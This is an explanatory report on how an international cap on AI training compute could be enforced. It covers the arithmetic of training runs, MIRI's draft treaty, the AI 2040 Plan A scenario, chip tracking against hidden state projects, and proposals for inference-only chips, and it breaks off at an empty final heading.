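# Enforcing limits on AI training against secret military programmes and many small developers

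## What a limit on AI training would restrict, and whom it would bind

A limit on AI training is a rule that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, or that requires approval for larger projects. Several research groups have proposed such a limit as the core of an international agreement, mostly because they fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help people to build weapons. The limit could work only if others could catch and stop violators, and two kinds of developer make that hard. A state can train models in secret, inside a military programme that admits no inspectors. Small firms, university groups and volunteers in many countries also train models. Few of them could manage a very large training run, but there are far too many of them to watch closely.

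### Training, inference and the arithmetic of a run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text or other data and adjust the weights a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Developers usually pre-train a model on broad data, then improve it through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful outputs).

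Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer from the finished model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that most AI compute nevertheless goes to inference, or running finished models, because so many people use them. It cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Since the same chips can do either job, an enforcer who counts the chips in a building learns how much training could happen there but still has to find out how much is happening.

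A treaty would also need a legal definition of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers one in a full draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The definition covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It excludes writing a better prompt for a finished model, because that doesn't change the parameters. So a developer could not escape the limit by relabelling a big run as fine-tuning, but could still improve an old model's performance by giving it more inference compute for each question. Scher and colleagues concede that this is a weakness in a plan built around training.

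Four quantities fix the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run gets. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, so at about 40% utilisation it delivers roughly 400 trillion useful FLOP per second.

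Sixteen H100s then deliver a combined 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second and reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and would take them about five years, but 1,000 H100s would finish it in about 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
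| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times depend on the assumed utilisation. Scher and colleagues say that sixteen H100s would need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula only if the chips run at their full rated 16-bit speed throughout.

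AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing power of one H100, which lets an inspector total a warehouse of mixed hardware in a single figure. Many chips do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that these operations should count for less. The draft treaty would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

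The formula also explains why a limit on total FLOP is rarely used alone. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot see how many operations those chips have performed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the campaign and research group Existential Risk Observatory, accordingly describes two kinds of compute threshold, one on the total of a run and one on the processing speed of a cluster. A speed limit works by making the forbidden total take too long to reach. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, on the ground that so few chips could not reach its ban at 10^24 FLOP in a useful time. This is a sound reason, since sixteen chips would need five years. But the draft also has a tighter ban, at 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models, and the same chips would reach it in about six months.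 The small-cluster exemption is therefore much less safe for post-training than for training from scratch.

### Why compute and not capability

The limit applies to compute because a developer can state how much a training run will use, and an authority can approve or refuse it, before the run starts. Banning dangerous abilities would be more natural, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A test of the finished model would come after the training the agreement was supposed to prevent.

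The other attraction of computing hardware is that it is physical. Sastry and colleagues list four features that set it apart from other ingredients of AI: large installations are detectable, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, chips can be quantified by speed, memory and bandwidth, and their supply is concentrated. None of this holds for an algorithm or a file of model weights, which anyone can copy easily and which the owner still has after a theft. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing them, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Tracking new AI chips could therefore begin at a handful of factories, whereas tracking programmers would mean following at least thousands of people.

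Compute is convenient to limit, but it measures capability only roughly. Sastry and colleagues call it a high-level proxy and warn that some improvements could change what a model can do without much extra compute. An American executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, set different reporting thresholds for different kinds of model. Companies generally had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a comparatively small model might be dangerous in that field. Proposed caps also vary by a factor of a thousand, with bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

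### The developers, and what an enforcer can see of each

**Large laboratories** are the easiest to watch. Google and Meta own their data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on partnerships with the big cloud companies. Data centres of this size leave traces, and the research organisation Epoch AI has catalogued many of them from permits, company documents and satellite images, without any right of inspection. But outsiders cannot see what the chips are doing. Before the 2023 order, Sastry and colleagues write, the American government typically learnt of a new frontier model when the company announced it. To check how the chips are used, an agreement would have to give inspectors access to the site or to the chips.

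The buildings where **smaller firms and research groups** keep their chips are hard to spot. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend but within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university department. A firm with 1,000 of them could pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of that size draws about one megawatt and typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The enforcer therefore has to rely on sales records, company documents and people who disclose what they know, but a small cluster also produces fewer records and involves fewer people.

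Many small developers, however, are **cloud customers** who rent chips from providers that already keep records. *Computing Power* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented compute outside China. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes four ways such providers could help a regulator: securing valuable models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules. A provider that bills by the chip and the hour knows two of the four terms in the formula and can look up a third, the chip's speed, so it can calculate the largest run a customer could have made. But each provider sees only its own share of a customer's computing, so a customer who splits a project among several providers, or rents through front companies, would look like several smaller ones unless the providers pool their records and check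 identities. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such identity checks.

**Open-weight developers** publish models whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Public release helps an enforcer, because outsiders can often estimate the compute used to train the model. The estimates are about 3×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have broken a ban at 10^24. After the release, an enforcer can no longer track the model, because a download leaves no chips to count and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues accept that existing open models will stay in use. They aim only to stop large modifications, which still need many chips, so they set a lower limit on post-training.

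That leaves **state and military projects**, which may have no customers, published papers or commercial landlord, and whose owner controls the police, the electricity records and the airspace. Other governments would depend on informants and on national technical means (their own satellites, signals intelligence and other sensors). Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner does not try to hide them, but that an owner who does try might conceal somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000. They call this estimate highly uncertain. By the table's figures, a hidden cluster at the bottom of that range would cross a 10^24 limit in three days, and one at the top would cross it in less than a working day. To cross a 10^26 limit, the smaller cluster would have to stay hidden for most of a year, which gives informants and intelligence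 services much longer to find it.

### Three tasks for an enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks.

One task is to ensure that no facility the enforcer already knows about uses its monitored chips to break the limit. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic can help. So can rerunning part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches. If doubt remains, the inspectors can have the power cut.

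The enforcer has a different task with new chips, which is to keep them all accounted for. That means tracking each chip from the factory, through packaging and transport, to a monitored building. The enforcer succeeds if every new chip that could contribute to a violation reaches a monitored building. A smuggled shipment is a failure even if nobody has trained anything on it yet.

The remaining task is to find undeclared chips that already exist when the agreement begins. It succeeds only if no facility above the threshold remains undetected.

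Monitoring new chips and searching for hidden ones depend on each other. Suppose a state joins with 50,000 undeclared chips in a bunker. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, that stock cannot grow, and investigators have a fixed number of chips to find. If new chips leak to hidden sites, the search never ends. A low threshold makes the search harder, because investigators must look for ever smaller clusters and soon face thousands of similar buildings. It affects monitoring less, since inspectors in a monitored hall check each chip whether the limit is high or low.

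*How to Catch a GPU* argues that, of the three tasks, the search for hidden capacity would fail first, and that existing proposals pay more attention to sites already under control. The ranking is persuasive within the paper's scope, but for the other two tasks the paper largely assumes that the inspection and tracking systems in the literature would work as designed. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and what anyone would do after catching a violator. The paper therefore makes a stronger case that hidden chips are hard to find than that known chips are easy to control.

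### The position in December 2026

No binding international cap on AI training exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI, but they set no limit.

The closest thing to such a limit in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways. None of the layers limits the compute used in a training run. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and the government appoints no common auditor.

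CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same White House statement, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

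A company could meet all these dates while training the largest model in history. The accord also lacks signatories that a training cap would need. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google is thus the only one of the three dominant cloud providers to have joined, and the accord does not bind foreign developers or any country's military programmes.

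## The case for counting every AI chip and inspecting its use

The White House accord leaves companies to check themselves, but supporters of an enforceable cap want governments to check the hardware instead. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states the principle behind this, which is that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside verification.

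The argument starts from the thousands of specialised chips that a large training run needs. If nearly all these chips sit in buildings that inspectors can enter, a cheat must either misuse chips in front of the inspectors or build up a separate stock while police, customs officers and intelligence agencies look for it. None of this depends on good faith, so two governments that expect each other to cheat could still sign an agreement. On this view, the obstacle is a lack of political will.

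The most detailed version is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so today's chips would still matter even if fast production soon made them a small part of the world's stock. Fifty thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world owns one million or a hundred million.

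They would not rely on owners to come forward, because some would refuse. Even if the rest complied, Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. Remote monitoring has a similar flaw, because an owner can decline to install the firmware it requires. With current technology, inspectors have to know where the chips are and be able to reach them.

### The draft agreement, article by article

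Article I forbids the parties to develop artificial superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply that test safely, so the article also treats any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then establish a violation by proving that a training run was too large, without having to prove what the developer intended.

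**Article III** puts the United States and China in charge. They form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and which other states may later join. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council coordinates inspections and keeps the technical rules up to date. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

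Consensus protects each country from being outvoted, but it also seems to let either founder block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site) on its own soil, because the Council approves these inspections. Article X of the draft addresses this by committing both countries to run their own verification with their own intelligence services. An American government that suspected China could therefore keep investigating without a Council vote.

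**Article IV** sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The run may use only methods from an approved list, and the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause.
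- Above 10^24 FLOP, the run is illegal. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23.

Chinese and American officials could thus each stop a mid-sized training run in the other's country. The Technical Body may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs above the ban's threshold.

Scher and colleagues picked the lower figure because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They set the upper figure, which DeepSeek-V3 already exceeds, conservatively because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. By watching what developers achieve with training runs between the two figures, inspectors would also learn how fast methods were improving and could tighten the thresholds to match.

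**Article V** gives each party 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared site and hand over a register of chip types, quantities and serial numbers. The party must then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

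Several details in this article close loopholes. Chips in one building count as a single cluster, and so do chips in different places if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, so an owner cannot avoid the rules by dividing a large cluster into nominally separate small ones. Broken chips still count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which stops an owner from writing off good chips as scrap and keeping them. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Gathering the chips together also makes them easier to disable if a government openly breaks the agreement.

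**Article VI** extends monitoring to chip factories, so that each new chip is supervised until it reaches a declared site. Trade in chips between parties is normally allowed, but trade in chipmaking machines needs the Council's consensus, because a chip lasts only a few years whereas a factory could supply a country long after it left the agreement. The Council may also cap annual chip production to stop anyone from building a large stockpile.

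Article VII gives inspectors continuous access to the declared sites to check what the chips are doing. If they cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off. Much of the argument depends on this default. Poor verification technology would leave more chips idle and make the agreement more expensive, but it would not by itself allow a forbidden training run at a declared site.

MIRI's *Summary* also describes the articles outside this core. **Articles VIII and IX** restrict research that would advance general AI or undermine verification. **Article X** protects whistleblowers and lets parties request challenge inspections. Under **Article XI**, a party has five days to answer an accusation, and **Article XII** permits responses from trade restrictions to military force. **Article XIII** allows the Technical Body to test new models. **Article XIV** requires a review conference every three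 years. Under **Article XV**, a party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that year the others may make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh all departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories. These cases show that states can accept intrusive checks, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean such checks would succeed with AI.

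### Where its authors expect trouble

They call the draft's numbers guesses, and the cluster threshold would cause the most trouble. They think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Yet Article V obliges states to find every cluster above 16.

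To close this gap, Scher and colleagues rely on domestic authorities, who can make owners report their chips, go through sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. These powers should work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but they do little when the government itself is hiding chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could sabotage its own search, and that consolidation might then give its rivals too little assurance. In that case they fall back on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections.

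An undetected site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit more than a hundredfold within a year, so the ban cannot guarantee that nobody exceeds it. The ban does provide a margin, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. A hidden project would have to keep breaking the ban for some time to reach that level, but nobody knows how much of the margin is safe to use up.

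The exemption for small clusters is already weak against post-training, and it looks weaker on the draft's own assumptions. If a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and gets half the chips' rated speed, sixteen H100s reach the post-training limit in 73 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues say the cluster threshold might have to drop to eight H100s.

Scher and colleagues also made a deliberate compromise on breakout time, the time from a violator's first breach to its gaining the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft allows chips and factories to remain so that people can keep using today's AI. A state that seized its monitored data centres could start training at once. If the world dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues prefer the milder plan and are optimistic that good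 verification and a real willingness to enforce would make up for the shorter warning.

Their most important caveat is that the agreement has to take effect before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, merely by being run. They judged in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". Once such a system exists, inspectors would have to control inference as well as training, which they say would be more invasive. Cheaper training would also make the thresholds less effective, which is why the draft restricts research.

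### Plan A: continued development under mutual inspection

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, builds on similar foundations for a different purpose. The project is a group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about an uncontrolled race. Its new scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation told as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

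Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They would move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work. According to the post, the project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and preparing the monitoring equipment would take one or two years.

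After that the plans differ. MIRI's draft would hold AI near its present level, possibly for decades. In Plan A, companies keep training better models inside the whitesites, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. Larger training runs resume in January 2030, once the two countries are confident that nobody can steal the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use them to work on making more powerful AI safe, with superintelligence following around 2040.

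The main reason to continue AI development rather than halt it is that agreements break down over time. Astral Codex Ten cites the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lapsed after a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the race would restart with little gained. Hidden projects would have progressed in the meantime, and better chips and methods would have made secret training easier. Plan A's supporters therefore think a pause is useful only if the world finishes something during it.

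That reasoning depends on how fast a hidden project could move. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader quoted the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. One branch of the scenario assumes a hidden project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

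A hidden project with 500,000 H100s would be a disaster by the standards of MIRI's draft, because at 40% utilisation it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes. Plan A can tolerate such a project because it compares the project with the legal ones. About half of the 200 million chips do AI research, so the legal projects have some 200 times as much research compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for larger cuts, a 200-fold cut makes it roughly 60 times slower. The hidden project would then need about ten years to make the progress that legal laboratories make in two months.

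The estimate is only as reliable as that ratio, and the project says its team had different intuitions about covert programmes and remains substantially uncertain. A hidden laboratory could also catch up without more chips. Plan A makes research on algorithms public, so the laboratory can read about every advance. To limit this benefit, the two governments steer developers towards gains that depend on larger amounts of compute, which a small project cannot copy. A hidden laboratory might also steal the weights of a legal model, or train its own model on a legal model's answers. Both shortcuts become more valuable as legal models improve. They would help less under MIRI's draft, because legal models would stay near their present level, though the draft can tolerate far fewer hidden chips.

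The larger stock of legal chips is also a danger. The AI Futures Project reports a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn it to unrestricted AI research if the deal failed. The project concedes that a version of the plan that limited compute would be easier to enforce. The scenario does include a safeguard, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their summary of an interview about the scenario. Each side would hold a switch that could destroy the other's new chips, or the two would build new data centres in third countries (for example, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada), where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war.

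| | MIRI's draft agreement | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models); approval needed above 10^22 | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Chips | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites within 120 days | About 98.5% of existing chips located; new chips sent to audited sites |
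| Research on algorithms | Restricted | Public, but steered towards methods that need a lot of compute |
| Main assumption | Few chips stay hidden, and training still needs many | A hidden project is too small to catch up before about 2040 |

### Why the checks should not depend on one another

Both plans would have to work against a state that studies the monitoring system for weaknesses. No single device is likely to withstand that for long, so researchers want several checks that fail for different reasons. They have proposed six largely independent ways to oversee AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as employees who can report a violation without losing their jobs.

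The six approaches are more likely to expose a violation if they work independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 40% chance of exposing a given violation. If they are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6^6, or about 5%. If all six rely on the same sensor readings, they succeed or fail together, and the violator escapes 60% of the time. In general, adding a check helps much less if a trick that defeats the existing checks also defeats the new one.

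Redundancy helps less with a secret site. Inspectors can use chip features and attached devices only where they have found the chips, so only the three approaches that depend on people remain. On the same invented figures, the chance of missing the violation rises from 5% to 22%. Satellites and intercepted communications would lower that chance. Even so, redundancy is a much stronger argument for watching declared data centres than for finding undeclared ones.

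The search for independent evidence can extend well beyond the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers a data centre's electrical infrastructure, its operator's digital systems and the physical enclosures around the hardware. It also discusses how rivals could verify hardware and code together. A monitoring device is itself a computer, so the state that hosts it may fear that it is a spying tool, and the state that relies on it may fear that the host has tampered with it. Scher co-wrote both this report and MIRI's draft, so the two are not entirely independent support for the idea.

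Some of this could start now, because governments already know how to keep registers, post inspectors, install cameras, interview staff and cut off power. Specialised equipment would take longer. Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development before features inside chips could resist a capable state that feared being caught, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Refitting existing chips might take another one or two years. Plan A's estimate of one or two years for its monitoring equipment is close to the optimistic end of this range.

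The equipment would cost little by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion and an increase of perhaps 0.1% to 1% in the cost of each new data centre. These figures exclude the much larger cost of chips that stand idle because inspectors cannot yet verify what they do.

### How far political will is the obstacle

There is some sign of interest. According to Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. This would fit the gradual route MIRI proposes. The two countries would first track their own chips and share limited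 information, then notify each other of major training runs, then test verification methods together, and only then agree on binding limits.

Building the tools would not commit anyone to using them, however, and the agreements would require a great deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A imagines a president who can quickly command laboratories, reorganise data centres and bind the country for a decade. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money and the legislation, and courts would hear the owners' claims. The objection applies even more to MIRI's draft, because it would also ban the companies' most valuable work and give them 120 days to hand over their chips for monitoring.

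Political will therefore involves more than a leader's decision to take AI seriously, because the amount required depends partly on the technology. A government gives up little by admitting inspectors who can confirm what a chip is doing without seeing a company's code or an army's plans. It gives up a lot if they need the code, the data and permanent access to the building, as Article IV and Article VII of MIRI's draft would allow. Better verification tools would reduce how much governments have to give up, so the technical work matters before politicians agree as well as after.

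Waiting may make a deal more likely but also riskier. In a reply to readers of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says that the plan "probably won't happen" because the American government would have to change course, but expects the chances to improve as AI's effects on the world grow. The author also warns that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated programming, and says that the plan looks better the earlier it starts. Scher and colleagues see the same danger in waiting, since each year there are more chips in the world and governments have more reason to hide some of them.

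## The case for replacing training chips with inference-only chips

Both of these plans need inspectors at the data centres because a standard AI chip can train a model as well as run one. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips run existing models but are practically useless for training new ones. The researchers call this a hardwired pause and think it could last about ten years.

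Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. They and a third member of the group, the economist Barry Eichengreen, also defended it in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. They argue that governments could both start and sustain a pause in AI development.

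### How the pause would proceed

Under the plan, the United States and China, preferably with other countries, would first halt production of training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells. As in the other plans, each government would pause only if it could check on the other.

Inference-only chips would take time to arrive. Until then, governments would have to register the vast majority of existing training chips and check that nobody trains on them. Owners would phase these chips out as replacements became available. People could keep using AI throughout, but eventually no country would have a large stock of hardware with which to restart the race.

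Mint suggests that some training could continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects that others can examine. These sites would need the close inspection that the rest of the plan tries to avoid, and a host government could seize their chips, so their size matters a good deal.

### What training needs that inference does not

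A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers, x, by a table of weights, W:

y = W × x

Inference repeats this through all the layers to produce an output. Training does the same, then measures the error in the output and works backwards. At each layer it needs two more multiplications and an update:

- error passed back to the layer before = Wᵀ × error at y
- gradient = error at y × xᵀ
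- new W = old W − step size × gradient

Here ᵀ means rows and columns are swapped, and the gradient measures how each weight affects the error. Each extra multiplication takes about as much arithmetic as the original one, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it.

Training also needs more memory than inference. The chips must keep each input x until the backward pass reaches it, and the usual training methods store running averages for every weight. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two or fewer for inference. A model with 100 billion weights would need up to 200 gigabytes to run and about 1,600 gigabytes to train, not counting the stored inputs.

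Large training runs also need fast connections between chips because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Inference is easier to divide, because two groups of chips can answer two customers without communicating.

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires. This is hard because the backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass. A designer has to remove something other than that multiplication, such as the ability to change the weights.

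### How to build a chip that cannot practically train

The most drastic design builds one model's weights into the chip, as the Canadian company Taalas already does. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, its first product, the HC1, holds the eight billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, so the update in the third line above cannot change them. The design is also fast, because the chip doesn't have to fetch its weights from separate memory. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, but AI Central found no independent tests.

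Even the HC1 has some rewritable memory, partly for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. A regulator would have to ban or lock this memory, or accept some fine-tuning.

Other designs could run several models but would have too little of something that training needs. One option is to cut arithmetic capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, because the work depends mainly on memory. A chip could therefore lose most of that capacity and still generate text well.

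However, a model also has to process the user's prompt, which does take a lot of arithmetic. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia and AMD now pair GPUs, which process the prompt, with specialised chips that generate the answer. This arrangement therefore still depends on GPUs, which the pause would ban. Chips for processing prompts would need a different restriction, such as slow links that stop thousands of them from working on one training run.

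A chip could also run its operations only in a fixed order, or load only models that regulators have approved. Holliday mentions the second possibility. The chip might, for instance, check a digital signature on the weights.

Specialising a chip for inference does not by itself prevent its use in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably repurpose some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes another workaround, on a very small scale, in which a phone's AI accelerator handles calculations with a model's frozen weights while the ordinary processor stores and updates a small adapter. Designers therefore have to consider what a chip can do in combination with other hardware.

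How strict the restriction must be also depends on how many chips are built. Suppose the world builds ten million inference-only chips, each able to train at 1% of the speed of a normal chip. If their owner can connect them, together they have the training capacity of 100,000 normal chips. To prevent this, the chips would have to train at far below 1% of normal speed, or the links between them would have to be very slow.

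### Why this should be easier to enforce

If the chips work as intended, inspectors can examine the design and check that the factory follows it, instead of monitoring every data centre where the chips end up. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would not reduce inspectors' work in this way, because it includes inference chips in its definition of AI chips. It also counts a cluster as large if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if it has little arithmetic capacity.

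The phase-out would also remove most of the "dry tinder" that Tom Davidson criticised in Plan A. Once it was complete, a country that broke the deal would have mostly inference-only chips. It would need to make or find training chips first, which would lengthen its breakout time, although a government that controlled a chip factory could go back to making an old design.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why the number of chips matters more as a pause goes on. It models two countries that stop improving their AI while their compute doubles every six months. If the country that is six months behind secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which its rival stopped. If it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.74 months, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Stricter monitoring could still deter the lagging country, but in Gan's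 example the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits after 18.9 months.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, so the dates mean little. The mechanism, which is driven by growth in training hardware, is more persuasive. A hardwired pause would stop that growth, although better training methods could still shorten the response time.

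Fithian's other argument is about scale. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. He and his co-authors think a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly further, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were for something else. They accept that inspectors may never catch someone who trains a small model on one computer.

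This makes their task easier than MIRI's. One hundred thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 5×10^26 FLOP in five months, some 500 times MIRI's limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about four years to do the same. But one at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range could do it in five months, and the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a Chinese covert project is 15 times larger than that. Fithian calls the scale of the necessary cheating "very favorable" for enforcement, and he is probably right about private companies at today's frontier. These estimates make his claim much more doubtful for a state that prepared in advance.

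### The training chips already in use

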